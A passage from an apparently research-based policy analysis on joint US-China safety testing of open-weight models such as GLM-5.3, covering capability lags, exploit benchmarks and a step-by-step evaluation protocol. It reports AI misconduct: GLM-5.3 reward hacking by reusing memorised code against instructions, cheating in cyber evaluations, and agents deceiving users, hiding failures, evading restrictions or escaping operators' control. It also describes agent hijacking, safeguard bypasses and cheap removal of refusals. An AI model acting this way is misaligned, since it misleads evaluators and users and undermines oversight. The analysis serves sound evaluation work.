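|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cybench, PACEbench, AgentCyberRange | Cybench, CVE-Bench, CTF-Archive-Diamond, ExploitBench |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, finding errors in laboratory protocols | Whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions, and in how much detail |
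| Loss of control | Self-replication, deception, deliberate underperformance | No dedicated test, though CAISI has looked for cheating |
| Persuasion | Shifts in the opinions of people and other models | None |
| Agent hijacking | Not a separate category in the Shanghai reports | A main subject since 2025 |
| Political content | A matter for the content rules | Agreement with CCP talking points, in 2025 only |

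Cyberattacks are the obvious place to start joint testing, since both sides already use Cybench. Its solutions are online, so the evaluators would learn little about dangerous ability from it, but they could use it to check that their harnesses give matching results before moving on to AgentCyberRange or ExploitBench. Politics could still disrupt the work. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put cyberattacks second in a list of six AI risks and named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that make them easier, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. American officials make similar complaints about Chinese models.

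Both countries fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a good test for this contains dangerous knowledge. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that sharing ways to test for such abilities would be among the most valuable results of contact between the two countries. He also warns that testing for an ability can come close to building it. If sharing techniques is too risky, he suggests the two sides discuss their general approach instead. That seems the more likely outcome for biology. Evaluators could compare how often a model refuses questions from public sets, which is roughly what CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and keep the harder questions private.

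Loss of control is in some ways the most promising subject, because a test of whether a model deceives its evaluators doesn't need to contain any weapons knowledge. The Chinese side has also published more on it than CAISI has, so the Americans could learn from them. But the tests would need adapting to open-weight models. One step in the Tsinghua-style chain is obtaining the weights, which a model could download if they are public. Tse and colleagues don't include loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. They do include the deliberate removal of safeguards through further training, which Chinese and American evaluators could both measure on the same downloaded file.

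The Shanghai reports do not cover agent hijacking, but it would still make a good joint test because CAISI's additions to AgentDojo are public and no government benefits when its companies' agents follow instructions in strangers' emails.

Political content should stay off the agenda, since the two sides could not agree on the right answers. Sheehan notes that China's early AI regulations aimed to protect its existing controls on information. The two sides also differ on what counts as a safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, finds that Framework 3.0 includes the catastrophic risks that worry Americans but adds threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". One clause lists other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, since they can cut off supplies. The two governments could still agree to test a model for hacking ability, provided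 that nobody asked them to agree on what "AI safety" means.

### State testing that nobody publishes

China's regulators require models to be registered and tested but, unlike CAISI, do not appear to publish results for individual models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests have begun to cover hacking or biology, or still deal mostly with forbidden content. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that more and more Chinese organisations were testing for safety, but that the science of measuring safety was immature in China, as it was elsewhere.

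Some state bodies clearly have the expertise to do more testing than they publish. TC260's draft guide to AI application security, from January 2026, lists the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and the national computer emergency response centre among its drafters. Both would be natural places to test frontier models, though helping to draft the guide does not prove that they do.

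A finding occasionally becomes public. Xiao writes that the China National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the product internally. Like CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek, this was a warning about a rival's product. If it came from a larger programme of secret tests, the scientists from Shanghai or Tsinghua who took part in a joint test might not know about that programme. American agencies can also test in secret, so evaluators on both sides could report their own results honestly without knowing what their governments had already learned about the same model.

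## What tests of open-weight models show about closed frontier models

A joint test would leave out closed models, which include most of the strongest models, regardless of what each government learns in private. A critic can object that the evaluators would be studying old dangers, since if an open-weight model can do something harmful, some closed model could probably do it months earlier. How much this matters depends partly on the lag between closed and open-weight models, which published estimates put at about three to nine months.

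### How long the lag is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, one of the shortest well-documented estimates of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model to date and found the last day on which the best existing model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day.

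The "significantly better" criterion makes the measured lag shorter. Benchmark scores contain random error, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled data. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

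The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi passed, and five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it did not reach. Epoch AI's method is closer to the second way of counting.

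Epoch AI also measured the average gap in points and got 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, also from May, therefore conflicts with Epoch AI's four-month estimate much less than the headlines suggest. CAISI measured the distance between two trend lines, used some private benchmarks, and compared Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones.

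UK AISI tested only cyber ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it. Both still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens.

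Both models did worse on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not reach the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model in cyber. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of long-term planning.

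GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods because several groups tested it. One of these tests is in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's public tracker that measures the time between each open-weight model and the first closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Who measured GLM-5.2 | On what | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
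| yaroslavvb | A public index of general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Every row covers the same model, so the spread from three and a half months to seven comes entirely from the choice of test and comparison. Public indexes tend to give the shorter figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI agrees that its own figure is probably too low for this reason. Private benchmarks can overstate the gap. The people who run them often send their questions to outside hosting companies so that the Chinese developer never sees them, and poor hosting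 can make an open-weight model look worse than it is.

The nine-month estimate, from November 2026, is a forecast. Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggested that the gap could grow to nine if American companies made their models harder to copy. It gave no source or method for the nine-month figure.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's estimate has risen by a month from the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. UK AISI's estimate has fallen from the lag of six to ten months it found in cyber through most of 2025. Both could be right, since Chinese developers may be catching up in cyber while falling slightly further behind elsewhere. Four to eight months is a fair range for planning a joint test, with shorter lags on short, well-defined tasks and longer ones on long tasks.

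### What a few months are worth

Months are a poor unit for judging danger, because a lag of four months means little in a slow field and a lot in a fast one. One way to convert them is to use the length of the tasks that a model can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months and the open-weight model trails by L months, the closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

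2^(L / D)

Suppose the best closed model completes eight-hour tasks half the time, and the task length that the best closed models complete at that rate doubles every four months. An open-weight model four months behind then completes four-hour tasks half the time, and one eight months behind completes two-hour tasks.

| Lag | Factor if length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 8 months |
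|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The right-hand column uses the rate in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. More recent measurements suggest a doubling time nearer four months. At that rate, a constant eight-month lag would mean a fourfold gap instead of a twofold one, so a government would be wrong to take comfort in a stable lag.

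The formula assumes steady progress, but progress in cyber has been very uneven. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The institute warned that its figure of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

A twofold gap in task length can also produce a much larger gap in results, because an attacker who gets halfway through a network may have gained little. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the model completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed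 nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, so the ratio is rough, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. Developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI says this may also make its estimate too low. If a company runs a model internally two months before anyone else can test it, a measured lag of four months is really six, and the factor rises from 2 to 2.8. Chinese developers also hold models back, though Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. Joint tests of published models could not measure either delay.

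### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The best evidence against the objection concerns one skill, building exploits (working attacks on software flaws). In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the CCP say that an American developer found the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) comparable in this skill to Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees do not name the developer, but the description fits Anthropic and a study it published on 29 September.

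Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders of important software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most concerned by the model's ability to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. The September study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a model anyone can download now has this ability.

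Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that UK AISI and CAISI had used to test Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. On Anthropic's benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this benchmark used 100 randomly chosen tasks and that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of them. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero.

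Four successes in a hundred are too few to rank GLM-5.3 confidently against other models. The ExploitBench result is stronger and differs clearly from the result in July, when Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks.

Anthropic has an interest in the finding because it sells closed models, competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation. But others found much the same. In a report on cyber abilities dated 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times.

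That fits Anthropic's result well. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, so if the two are equally good at building exploits, the lag in this skill is about four months. The House committees conclude that Americans can no longer assume a safe lag of six months in cyber. They seem to be right about exploits, although some lag remains.

Other measures put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that the model trails them by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, which would be close to the assumption that the committees reject. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on building exploits. An average over many benchmarks can differ from a result on two, and Epoch AI has its own method for measuring the lag.

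By August, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos 5. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported Z.ai's own figures comparing it with GLM-5.3, which nobody had verified at the time. The two models were nearly level at finding and confirming flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%. Mythos 5 was better at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 78.0% on ExploitBench against 54.4% for GLM-5.3. It also completed 247 tasks in a separate six-hour test, while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

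The scores for finding flaws may partly reflect memory. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find vulnerabilities in open-source code. Code recalled from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* notes that this broke no rule in that test, but it leaves unclear how much the model discovered and how much it remembered. A model that relies on remembered code should do worse on code it has never seen. The same problem could affect American models, so it doesn't necessarily change the gap.

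The finding weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A joint test of GLM-5.3 in September would have covered an ability that had led an American company to restrict a model in April, but it would have revealed little about Mythos 5.

### What carries over to closed models

If a joint test shows that an open-weight model can do something dangerous, evaluators can be fairly confident that the best closed models can do it too, because open-weight models usually lag behind them in every field that matters here. If the test shows that the model cannot do it, evaluators learn almost nothing about closed models and cannot conclude that they are safe. For example, UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 in the summer could not have shown what Mythos Preview could already do.

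Testing methods carry over best from open-weight to closed models. UK AISI ran the same tasks on both, with the same number of attempts and the same token limit. Two teams that learn to get matching scores for GLM-5.3 could each use the same procedure on closed models at home, without sharing the results. Task sets carry over only while they remain hard enough, and a set that suits today's open-weight models may be too easy for closed ones before the joint report is published. Evaluators would therefore need to include tasks that no open-weight model can yet do.

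Some kinds of failure also appear in both open-weight and closed models. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by breaking the task's rules. UK AISI had reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Testers have also recorded suspicion of being tested in both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. So a joint team that found a new way of cheating in an open-weight model would have good reason to look for it in closed ones.

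How often a model fails in these ways depends on how its developer trained it, so rates measured on GLM-5.3 are not a reliable guide to rates for Claude or GPT. According to The Straits Times, Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that such agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had. The American incidents involved more capable models, and a developer's own staff may give a model more tools and freedom than an outside tester would, so this difference does not show that the Chinese models are better behaved.

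Findings about safeguards carry over least to closed models. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but none of the same methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Filters, monitoring and bans work only on a developer's own service. Z.ai screens and monitors use of its service, and it planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but a test of the downloaded model doesn't cover these measures. Chinese and American evaluators who want to learn about monitoring will have to discuss it separately, and closed developers have most of the experience with it.

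### When the open model has learned from a closed one

Open-weight and closed models may be more closely related than the discussion above implies, because a developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's, a practice called distillation. The House committees say federal investigations caught major Chinese developers collecting outputs from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that their progress depends on this, according to Tom's Hardware.

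If an open-weight model learned a skill from a closed model's outputs, the closed model must have had at least part of that skill when the developer collected them. The open-weight model may also have picked up some of the closed model's habits, including bad ones, so a shared failure would be less surprising and would be weaker evidence about AI models in general. Evaluators who find the same flaw in GPT and in a model trained on GPT's answers have only one independent observation, though they might think they have two.

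Distillation can also make a student look closer to its teacher than it is. The student learns from the teacher's answers to questions its developer chose, so it will probably do best on benchmarks that resemble those questions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain why K3, a generally strong model, was so far behind at building exploits.

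GLM-5.3 fits that explanation less well. It is strong at this skill, and outsiders could hardly have collected many exploits from Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders could use. Z.ai attributes the skill to further training on practical tasks. Its scientists could have used outputs from other American models in that training, but benchmark scores cannot show whether they did. A Chinese developer that took part in a joint test could help by describing where its training data came from, though it would have strong commercial and legal reasons not to.

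Distillation also makes past lags less reliable for predicting future ones. If Chinese developers have kept pace partly by copying, then the lag depends on how easy copying is. Anthropic and others have been making it harder by hiding much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. The forecast of nine months is based on this reasoning. A joint programme would have to measure the lag again with each new model, because a figure from the spring could be well out of date by the autumn.

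### Retraining a model to find its worst case

Several groups have retrained open-weight models, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous they could become. Some tried to remove the models' refusals, and others tried to make the models more capable.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model further to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The retrained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. In biology, they did slightly better than other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI used these results to support its decision to publish the weights. The study was careful, but OpenAI ran it and wanted to release the model, and the comparison with other open-weight models was bound to become outdated quickly.

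In 2026, independent researchers evaluated Kimi K2.5, which its developer had released without publishing a safety evaluation. They found that its knowledge of dangerous subjects was similar to that of the leading closed models of the previous winter, but that it refused far fewer requests about chemical and biological weapons. Inexpensive further training removed most of the remaining refusals. The researchers did not find a frontier-level ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

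Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 included a similar step. As released, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware. After the researchers modified the weights, the refusal rate fell to 6%, and to 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Kumari reports that the modified model could still do most ordinary tasks. The House committees estimate that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Running the full model afterwards takes expensive hardware, which deters casual users more than organised groups.

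These studies show that refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, but they provide much less evidence about how much ability an attacker could add. OpenAI's attempt in 2025 did not add enough to match o3, but Z.ai reports that further training of GLM-5.2's base model more than doubled its ExploitBench score in about two months. Z.ai is a leading developer with far more skill and computing power than most attackers, so this is roughly an upper estimate of what a few months' retraining can do. UK AISI did not try to optimise the open-weight models it tested and says its results probably slightly understate the models' abilities. GLM-5.3's improvement suggests that the gap is more than slight for anyone able to retrain a model.

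For a closed model, a study of this kind mainly measures what someone who stole the weights, or the developer's own staff, could do, because ordinary users cannot freely retrain the model. Only the developer or evaluators it trusts can run the experiment on a closed model, but Chinese and American teams could each run it on an open-weight model and compare how far the scores rose. They would have to agree beforehand not to publish the retrained weights or the training data, particularly in biology, where a successful experiment would create a dangerous model.

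### A release cannot be recalled

Open-weight models can also be used to do harm, even though they lag behind closed ones. When Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dangerous, it could limit who used it, but UK AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model persistent and irreversible.

A released model can also become more useful to attackers over time, as people build better tools around it and learn to prompt it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The researchers did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Z.ai, the model's developer, can block such requests on its own service but not on copies that others run.

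Low running costs add to the problem. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was much weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, and so wouldn't need a high success rate.

Open release also helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face is also a technology company with its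 own engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to how hospitals would cope.

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar abilities. On that view, a test of open-weight models trails the frontier but comes at about the time the danger becomes widespread, when hospitals, banks and power companies in both countries can be attacked with the same downloadable model.

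CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Nobody could withdraw them by then, so the results could help defenders decide what to repair first but could not affect the release. Joint evaluators who wanted to influence that decision would need access before the release, as Z.ai's chosen security partners had, but they would then be testing a model whose weights were still private.

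## What testing together adds to testing alone

CAISI can test GLM-5.3 and Shanghai AI Laboratory can test gpt-oss without help from the other's country. Both have the weights, and much of the software and many of the tasks are public. A joint test is therefore worthwhile only if it produces something they could not get by testing separately and reading each other's reports.

Evaluators can check some of each other's results without any contact. A Chinese institute could run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 and publish its score beside the 32% that UK AISI and CAISI reported. Matching scores would give readers more reason to believe both. But if the scores differed, nobody could explain the difference, because each team would have only its own evidence. The three institutes that tested Llama in 2024 explained their different maths scores only after exchanging code and logs.

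The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly warns that evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model when they use different risk categories, benchmarks and attack tasks. It recommends starting with exchanges about methods and joint evaluations, and only later exploring mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's results. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and CAICT staff contributed.

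### What each side would gain

The United States already has UK AISI to check its results, so a Chinese partner would have to offer something more. It could improve testing in Chinese. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation is not enough, partly because English names left in a translated prompt produce an odd mixture of languages. But the Network already has Mandarin speakers, and Australia reran the Mandarin prompts on a different set-up. A mainland team would mostly add knowledge of local slang, payment apps and common scams, which is useful but not a decisive reason to test together.

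A more valuable benefit of joint testing would be learning where Chinese evaluators set their thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory judges models against its yellow and red lines, while CAISI reports how far a Chinese model trails American ones. If both teams worked from the same score for a model, the Americans could see what level of hacking ability worries Chinese evaluators. Sheehan argues, in a passage quoted by a Jewish World Review column, that without such visibility, leaders on each side will assume the other is neglecting safety to win.

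Chinese evaluators could also make a warning more persuasive in China. Z.ai can dismiss an American report on GLM-5.3 as the work of a rival country, but that would be harder if a Shanghai laboratory had obtained the same result. Americans have a stake in whether such warnings work. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites the argument that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic.

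China's interest is partly commercial. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 as examples of a policy of spreading Chinese technology abroad. A foreign buyer would probably trust a security result signed by American evaluators more than one from the developer. Chinese developers would also want a say in the tests if Washington adopted a proposal in Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*. The proposal would require sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed American safety certification before hosting them.

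A joint result would help Chinese developers less within the US government. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products in October, citing supply-chain and data-security risks among others. Tests of downloaded weights cannot settle most of those concerns. A joint result could also hurt the developer. If a joint team confirmed that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, the company could no longer attribute the finding to American bias, so it might prefer that nobody from China took part.

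Third countries may gain the most, because they use models from both sides and few of them can test those models well. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found that most were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation. According to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, endorsed open-source models with "strong security assurance" in July. That phrase means little until somebody defines assurance. A government in Jakarta or Lima would find it easier to use one result that both American and Chinese evaluators accepted than two conflicting ones.

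Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, sees a benefit to the two powers as well. He works for an American technology think tank and fears that a major AI failure would lead third countries to impose duplicate testing requirements. Shared results might reduce the duplication, but those countries would still need local tests, since neither the US nor China is likely to do much testing in Kiswahili or Telugu.

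Both sides would also gain working contacts. The two governments are setting up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik. Testers who had spent weeks reconciling their logs would know whom to ask about a warning and what the other side means by a "successful" attack.

At first, joint testing would add a technical record that both teams accept. Officials in either government could ignore that record, and none of the likely Chinese partners could commit the Chinese government by signing a report.

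### One test, step by step

Rivals have tested each other's models before. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models that year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a plan by two allies, the British and American AI safety institutes, to run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model.

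Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory want to know how easily attackers can hijack agents built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, and on Reflection's Beam 1.0, an American one. Anyone can download both models. The teams choose the common-protocol design.

The two teams begin by agreeing on the exact weights to test. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of a file, and changing one number in the file changes the hash completely. Each team hashes every file it has downloaded, including the small ones that tell the software how to format a conversation, and the two compare lists. Matching hashes prove that the teams have the same files, but the teams could still run them differently, because software can compress a model as it loads. They therefore also agree on the numerical precision.

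Next they agree on hosting and the harness. Each team uses its own machines, because an outside hosting company might substitute another model or change a setting. They fix all software versions and make the simulated tools return the same output every time. Seah and colleagues faced unpredictable outputs in the Network's agent test because some public datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, so the members wrote the tools by hand. The American and Chinese teams would then try the whole set-up on a few Cybench exercises and repair any differences before the real test begins.

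Both teams run a public set of tasks, which might consist of AgentDojo tasks and new ones that they have written together. Each team also writes a held-back set, which it runs alone and does not show to the other. Before the test, each team publishes a hash of its held-back set, so that if it later releases the tasks, it can prove that it did not change them after seeing the results. If a model resists attacks much better on the public set than on both held-back sets, its developer may have trained it on the public tasks. If only one held-back set gives an unusual result, there may be a problem with those tasks.

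Then the teams set the number of attempts, the token limit, the temperature and the attacks that each team may use. The Network found that such settings sometimes change a score a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Using the same settings also makes it harder for a team to favor its own country's model by attacking the other one more persistently.

The teams should also publicly register the scoring rule before anyone runs a task. In the Network's test, an agent failed a hijacking task if it carried out any part of the hidden instruction or refused the user's innocent request outright. CAISI counts a hijacking when the agent carries out the hidden instruction. An agent that refused every request would therefore fail every task under the Network's rule but record no hijackings under CAISI's. The registered rule should also cover how to treat runs that crash and how large a gap between the teams'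 results will count as a disagreement.

Each team runs the test without seeing the other's results, then publishes a hash of its results file. The teams exchange scores and full logs only after both hashes are public, so neither can adjust its figures to match the other's or to make its rival look worse.

Open weights let each team check whether the other's transcripts came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which neither could do with a closed model. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so anyone with the weights can feed in a transcript and calculate how likely the model was to write it. If a team had invented a transcript or used another model, the transcript would probably contain many tokens that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would almost never produce. The check wouldn't expose a team that made 50 attempts and submitted the ten it liked best.

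If the scores differ, each team applies its own grading to the other's transcripts. Suppose the Americans count 30% of their runs as hijackings and the Chinese count 15% of theirs. If the American graders also find 30% in the Chinese transcripts, the teams are grading differently. If they find 15%, the agents behaved differently in the two sets of runs, and the teams should check whether the hosting, the harness or chance explains the difference.

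Finally, the teams publish a report, which should give both teams' original scores and any corrected ones, describe the differences they could not explain, and include each team's interpretation of the result. They would also need to agree at the start that neither can stop the other from publishing its own figures. If they discover an attack that works well on products already in use, they should tell the developers before publishing.

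Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours "parallel" action, a term it takes from Sheehan, in which neither side makes its testing depend on a concession from the other. This protocol fits that idea fairly well, because if one team withdrew halfway, the other would still have a complete test of its own.

### How many runs the teams need

The teams can follow every step and still get different scores by chance. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network in one attempt out of ten, an observed rate of 10%. To see what true rates are compatible with that result, a statistician calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common method, named after Edwin Wilson, uses the formula

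(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this comes to 0.21 ± 0.19, or about 2% to 40%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives a range from under 1% to about 45%. By either method, K3 could be a model that almost never completes the network or one that does so two times in five.

Suppose a Chinese team repeats the test and K3 succeeds in four attempts out of ten. Fisher's exact test shows that this would be weak evidence of a real difference, though newspapers would report that the Chinese team had found the model four times as dangerous. If the two set-ups were equivalent, the five successes could fall anywhere among the 20 runs, which gives 15,504 possible arrangements. In 4,704 of them, one team gets at least four of the five successes. Chance alone would therefore produce a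 split at least this uneven about 30% of the time (p ≈ 0.30), far above the usual 5% limit for calling a difference reliable.

If the proportions stayed the same, more runs would lower the p-value to about 0.065 with 20 runs each (2 and 8 successes) and about 0.015 with 30 runs each (3 and 12 successes). But the teams cannot count on getting exactly those proportions, so the table shows roughly how many runs each team would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with Fisher's test at the 5% level.

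| True success rates in the two set-ups | Runs per team |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 40 |
| 10% and 30% | 70 |
| 10% and 20% | 220 |
| 50% and 60% | 410 |

These numbers of runs are affordable. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 40 runs would cost each team less than $2,000 and 220 runs about $10,000. Staff time would be the main constraint. CAISI has a small budget, and American developers released 59 notable models last year, according to Lee and Hedlin. Reconciling logs with evaluators in Shanghai would take staff time away from work on new American models.

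A large p-value also doesn't show that the teams agree. With ten runs each, they could hardly detect any disagreement, so finding none is very weak evidence of agreement. To claim agreement, they should choose a margin in advance and show that the difference between their rates is smaller. If the true rate is 10% in both set-ups and the margin is 10 percentage points, each team needs around 155 runs for an 80% chance of showing this. If the true rate is 50%, each needs around 430 runs.

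Teams that use many tasks can detect differences between their set-ups more easily by comparing results task by task. Suppose two teams each attempt the same 40 exercises once, and the first solves 18 and the second 10. Fisher's test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.10. But suppose the teams got the same result on 30 of the exercises, and the first team solved nine of the other ten while the second solved one. If the set-ups were equivalent, either team would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those ten, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time. The teams would also know which exercises to examine first.

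If no hijacking attack succeeds in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which is a lot for an agent that reads thousands of emails. If the teams compare 20 separate scores from these tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ even if nothing is wrong. They should therefore name the most important comparison when they register the scoring rule.

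### What each side would expose

Bucknall and colleagues give the most systematic account of the risks of working with a rival on AI safety. They list four and rate several kinds of cooperation on each. The last column of the table adds what changes when the tested model's weights are already public.

| Risk | Joint evaluation | Shared protocols | With public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI in general more capable | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Little change |
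| Helping the rival catch up | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | The rival gets no new model but may learn elicitation skills |
| Revealing other sensitive information | Moderate | Minimal | No change, because the danger is in the tasks |
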